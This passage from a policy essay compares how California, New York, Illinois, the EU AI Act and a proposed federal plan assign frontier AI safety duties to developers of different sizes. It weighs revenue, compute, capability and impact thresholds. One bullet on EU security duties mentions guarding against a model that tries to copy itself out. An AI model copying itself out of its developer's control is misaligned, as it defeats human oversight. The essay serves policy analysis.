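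SB 53 uses the same definition of catastrophic risk whatever the developer's resources. It covers foreseeable and material risks of a model contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack.

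The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook that gives the same instructions as its model, but not a competitor's chatbot. This exclusion is stricter than the marginal-risk clauses in several companies' own frameworks, and it applies equally to rich and poor developers.

SB 53 sets no risk limit for any developer, so it doesn't formally let smaller developers impose more risk. A large developer must describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but it chooses its own thresholds. A large company with a weak framework could therefore comply with the law and still release a very dangerous model.

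In practice, the law gives the smaller developer a little more freedom. Suppose both companies publish frameworks promising not to release a model until outside experts have tested it, and both then release one early. Neither has broken a limit on risk, but California can fine the larger company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The smaller company faces no fine for ignoring its framework because it had no duty to publish one.

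The legislature's reasons are mostly about risk. It wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. It also said that developers should take care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, without mentioning their wealth. So revenue seems to serve partly as a rough measure of how advanced a company is. But under the law, California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates each year so that the "large" category covers "well-resourced" developers, which aren't always advanced.

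#### New York's amended law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and a much-changed version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two thresholds as California's law and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk.

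A smaller frontier developer must still publish basic facts about its models. It must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or having good reason to believe so. Only large developers need a safety framework and face fines, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those maximums don't depend on revenue.

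Large developers also can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement mainly covers the company's ownership and contact details, so a company could complete it correctly even if its model were far too dangerous to release.

The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined large developers partly by whether they had spent more than $100 million on computing power, so a company that had spent less could have released a model that a bigger spender had to hold back. The March amendments removed the ban, so the law now exempts smaller developers only from documents, filings and fines.

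The Act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI models. Universities generally have far less computing power than the leading companies, but the exemption depends on the type of institution, so it would also cover a very rich university.

#### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York.

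Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* says the Illinois law covers any frontier developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the disclosure and whistleblower rules begin in January 2027, while large developers have until January 2028 to meet the framework and audit duties.

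The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the framework permits a 5% chance of disaster, a release with a 4% chance could pass. Exempting a smaller company from the audit therefore doesn't raise its risk limit, because the audit doesn't set one for any company. However, fewer people would notice if the exempt company ignored its framework.

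The three states' laws leave a gap that would be dangerous, according to the economics of accidents. Companies that can't pay for the harm they cause have less reason to be careful, and remedies include compulsory insurance and checks before release. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires insurance, and all three states reserve their most demanding duties for companies with more revenue.

### The European Union

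The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold for its safety duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that every company with such a model on the EU market has to meet the Act's safety requirements unless the European AI Office gives it a waiver. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but a lack of resources is not grounds for rebuttal.

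Companies can comply by signing the Code of Practice, which spells out the duties in more detail. Kodama and Chen list some of them:

- **Security:** signatories must at least protect their models against outsiders who don't work for a government and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out.
- **Evaluation:** independent evaluators should test each new frontier model, with enough access, staff and computing power, and preferably at least twenty business days before release.
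- **Incidents:** companies have between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

A small developer would find some of this expensive. But a developer of any size can skip the outside evaluation if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. Because that exemption depends on risk, it may help small companies that are behind the leaders without excusing one that has caught up.

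Under Article 56 of the Act, reporting commitments in codes of practice should reflect differences in companies' size and capacity. The article has no such provision for security or risk reduction. The Code lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers may accept different amounts, but a company can't cite its small budget as a reason to protect a model less.

The EU's approach to fines differs from the American one. Article 101 caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover, and €15 million, or 37.5% of turnover, for a company with €40 million. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate.

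For breaches covered by Article 99, such as failures by the makers of high-risk systems, the Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum. If that rule applied to the company with €40 million in turnover, its maximum fine would fall from €15 million to €1.2 million. But the rule covers only fines under Article 99, so a small developer of a powerful general-purpose model doesn't benefit from it.

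The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the package postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay gives a small company more time to comply, but it doesn't change the compute threshold for general-purpose models, because the postponed duties depend mainly on what a system is for.

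### A small company with a very capable model

Suppose the developer with $100 million in assets earns $40 million a year and has a model as capable as any that the $10 billion developer sells. It offers the model in the EU and all three states. Its legal obligations depend heavily on how it made the model.

In the first column of the table, the developer spent $60 million training the model from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. In the other columns, it used *distillation*, which means training a model to imitate a larger one, and needed much less computing power.

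| Law | 1.2 × 10^26 operations | 5 × 10^25 operations | 5 × 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Basic publication and incident reports | No duties | No duties |
| New York | Basic publication and faster incident reports | No duties | No duties |
| Illinois | Duties similar to California's, with no audit | No duties | No duties |
| EU | Full safety duties | Full safety duties | Full safety duties only if the EU singles the model out |

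The three models could do equal harm, and the company has the same revenue in every case. The EU treats the first two alike because both pass its threshold and the company can't show that either is less capable than the leading models. It could also classify the third as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as test results or the number of users. Under the state laws, the smaller training run alone removes every duty for frontier developers.

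The $10 billion developer would benefit from the same gap. Its framework under SB 53 has to cover its frontier models, and a distilled model that used 5 × 10^25 operations isn't one. But the larger company has probably trained a bigger model too, so it already has a framework, risk assessors and an auditor, and may well apply them to the distilled model anyway.

Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York's original law covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed them from its coverage. That change matters more for the smaller developer in this example than the revenue threshold, because the compute threshold removes all of the developer's duties and the revenue threshold removes only some.

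Modifying another company's model raises a similar problem. Suppose the smaller developer downloads published weights that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and uses another 10^22 to give the model a dangerous skill. Under SB 53, the original training counts toward whether the result is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used", or intends to use, the computing power required for a frontier model, and this company has used only a 20,000th as much as the original developer. Under the most likely reading, it made a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer, though a court might disagree.

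### Which threshold should decide

Governor Newsom of California asked a group of academics for advice in 2024, after vetoing an earlier safety bill. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), describes four kinds of threshold. The table shows how each would apply to the company with low revenue and a capable model.

| What the threshold measures | Example from another field | When the developer can know | Would it cover this company? |
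|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its staff or revenue | Employers with ten or fewer workers may skip some injury records | Before training | No |
| The cost of the model, in money or computing power | Factories need permits above a certain amount of pollution | Before training, roughly | Only if it used enough computing power |
| The model, such as its test results | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training | Yes, if the tests work |
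| The impact, such as the number of users | Platforms with 45 million monthly EU users face extra scrutiny | After release | Only once the model is popular |

Bommasani and colleagues say that a threshold should match the purpose of the rule. Revenue or headcount suits a rule meant to spare start-ups paperwork, and test results suit one meant to prevent misuse. They warn against using ordinary measures of company size for frontier AI, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. They add that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could look small by headcount. A size threshold might also cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

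SB 53 became law three months after their report and partly follows its advice. The law applies the compute test first, so it doesn't regulate a supermarket chain that has never trained a frontier model. But it then uses revenue, an ordinary measure of company size, to decide who must assess catastrophic risk, so a small company with a risky model doesn't have to.

US law on lead in toys separates the two purposes. It excuses very small manufacturers from some outside testing, but their toys must still meet the lead limit. No American AI law could currently do the same, because none of the three states has set a limit for small developers to meet.

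#### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that the law should apply to large AI companies as a whole, whatever models they make. Its illustrative threshold is $1 billion in spending on AI research and development, either in the previous year or planned for the current one.

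Much of their case is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which got better answers by spending more time on each question, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. A hundred small models working together might also be more dangerous than one large model, though each would fall below that threshold.

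Training compute is also getting harder to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the computing power used to generate artificial training data or used in failed runs. If states decided differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

A law aimed at the company could deal with dangers that don't come from a particular model. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or hire someone who sabotages its security.

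Research spending is a better measure than revenue for start-ups that spend heavily on research before they sell anything. A company that has raised $5 billion, spends $3 billion a year on research and has no revenue would not count as "large" under California's law, but the Carnegie threshold would cover it immediately. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but the Carnegie authors think existing legal doctrines on common control could prevent this, especially because so few companies are involved.

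But the Carnegie threshold works less well for the company with $40 million in revenue, which would be covered only if it spent 25 times its revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They suggest making infrastructure more resilient and mention restricting the use or possession of powerful models, which they fear would threaten personal liberty. Their proposal works best while only rich companies can build the most dangerous models, but cheap distillation weakens that link between wealth and risk.

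#### Letting capability decide

Maldonado would regulate models by their capability. She writes for the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank behind the €400,000 estimate, and worries about regulating too many models as well as too few. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which will be far behind the leaders by then. Models that inherit dangerous abilities from larger ones could fall below the threshold because they take less compute to train.

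Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. She prefers the EU's approach to the American one because the EU compares models with the most advanced ones available and lets the Commission change the compute threshold without a new law. California's annual review only produces recommendations.

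Basing duties on capability would be fairest to the two developers, since equally capable models would bring equal duties. Capability is also closer to what the public cares about than revenue or computing power is. But a developer can't measure a model's capabilities until training is under way, which is too late for duties that apply from the start, such as securing the weights.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding a dangerous ability in a model brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. That reason might be especially strong for a poor company, because the legal duties would take a larger share of its budget. To avoid this, someone other than the developer would have to run the tests, or the law would have to require testing before anyone knew whether the other duties applied.

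A combination of thresholds is therefore more attractive than any one of them. Bommasani and colleagues would use computing power only as a first filter, if at all, and then look more closely at risk or impact. They also want outsiders to be able to check whether a company is covered. An earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, which led to what Bommasani and colleagues call "widespread null compliance".

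A filter would need to be low, perhaps lower than the EU's, to catch the small company with a distilled model, and it would then catch many harmless models too. This would not matter much with a cheap test for dangerous abilities. In the example of the twenty small developers, $2 million of testing found a company causing $400 million of expected harm. But no test is yet reliable enough to replace the other thresholds for every kind of danger.

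### Proposals for a federal law

Congress has not yet passed a frontier safety law. According to Maldonado, the draft Great American AI Act, which has bipartisan support in the House, uses the same compute threshold as the state laws. It would therefore also miss capable models trained with less compute than the threshold.

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a more ambitious plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It proposes that federal regulators set minimum safety standards instead of letting companies write their own. The government would examine each covered developer and could temporarily stop a dangerous release. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The regulator could tighten the standards over time but could not reduce the public's safety margins.

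The plan covers a developer only if it has trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. It would almost certainly cover the larger developer in the example. It would not cover the smaller one, which spent $60 million on its training run, even though the smaller developer's model is just as capable and meets the 10^26 threshold.

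This exemption would matter much more than those in state law. California excuses small developers from writing a framework of their own rules, while ARI's plan would excuse them from the government's minimum standards. If those standards required, say, protection against theft by organised criminals, a larger company would have to provide it, but a smaller one could release an equally dangerous model without it and so impose more risk.

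A company could also fall below the spending threshold while still selling the model that put it above. If a developer spent $300 million on training one year and almost nothing the next, the threshold, read literally, would no longer cover it, although the model would be as dangerous as before. Counting spending over several years would fix this, but would still miss a developer whose model was cheap to make.

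ARI says it wants to concentrate on a handful of well-resourced developers because the most pressing risks are there. That is a reasonable way to use a small team of government examiners, who can't inspect every start-up, but a weaker reason to exempt start-ups from the standards themselves. ARI expects computing power to become a worse guide as training gets more efficient, so it wants the regulator to review the computing threshold regularly and eventually adopt a definition based on capability. But it proposes no similar change to the $100 million spending requirement. If that requirement stayed in place, a company whose model met the new definition could still be exempt because it had not spent enough.
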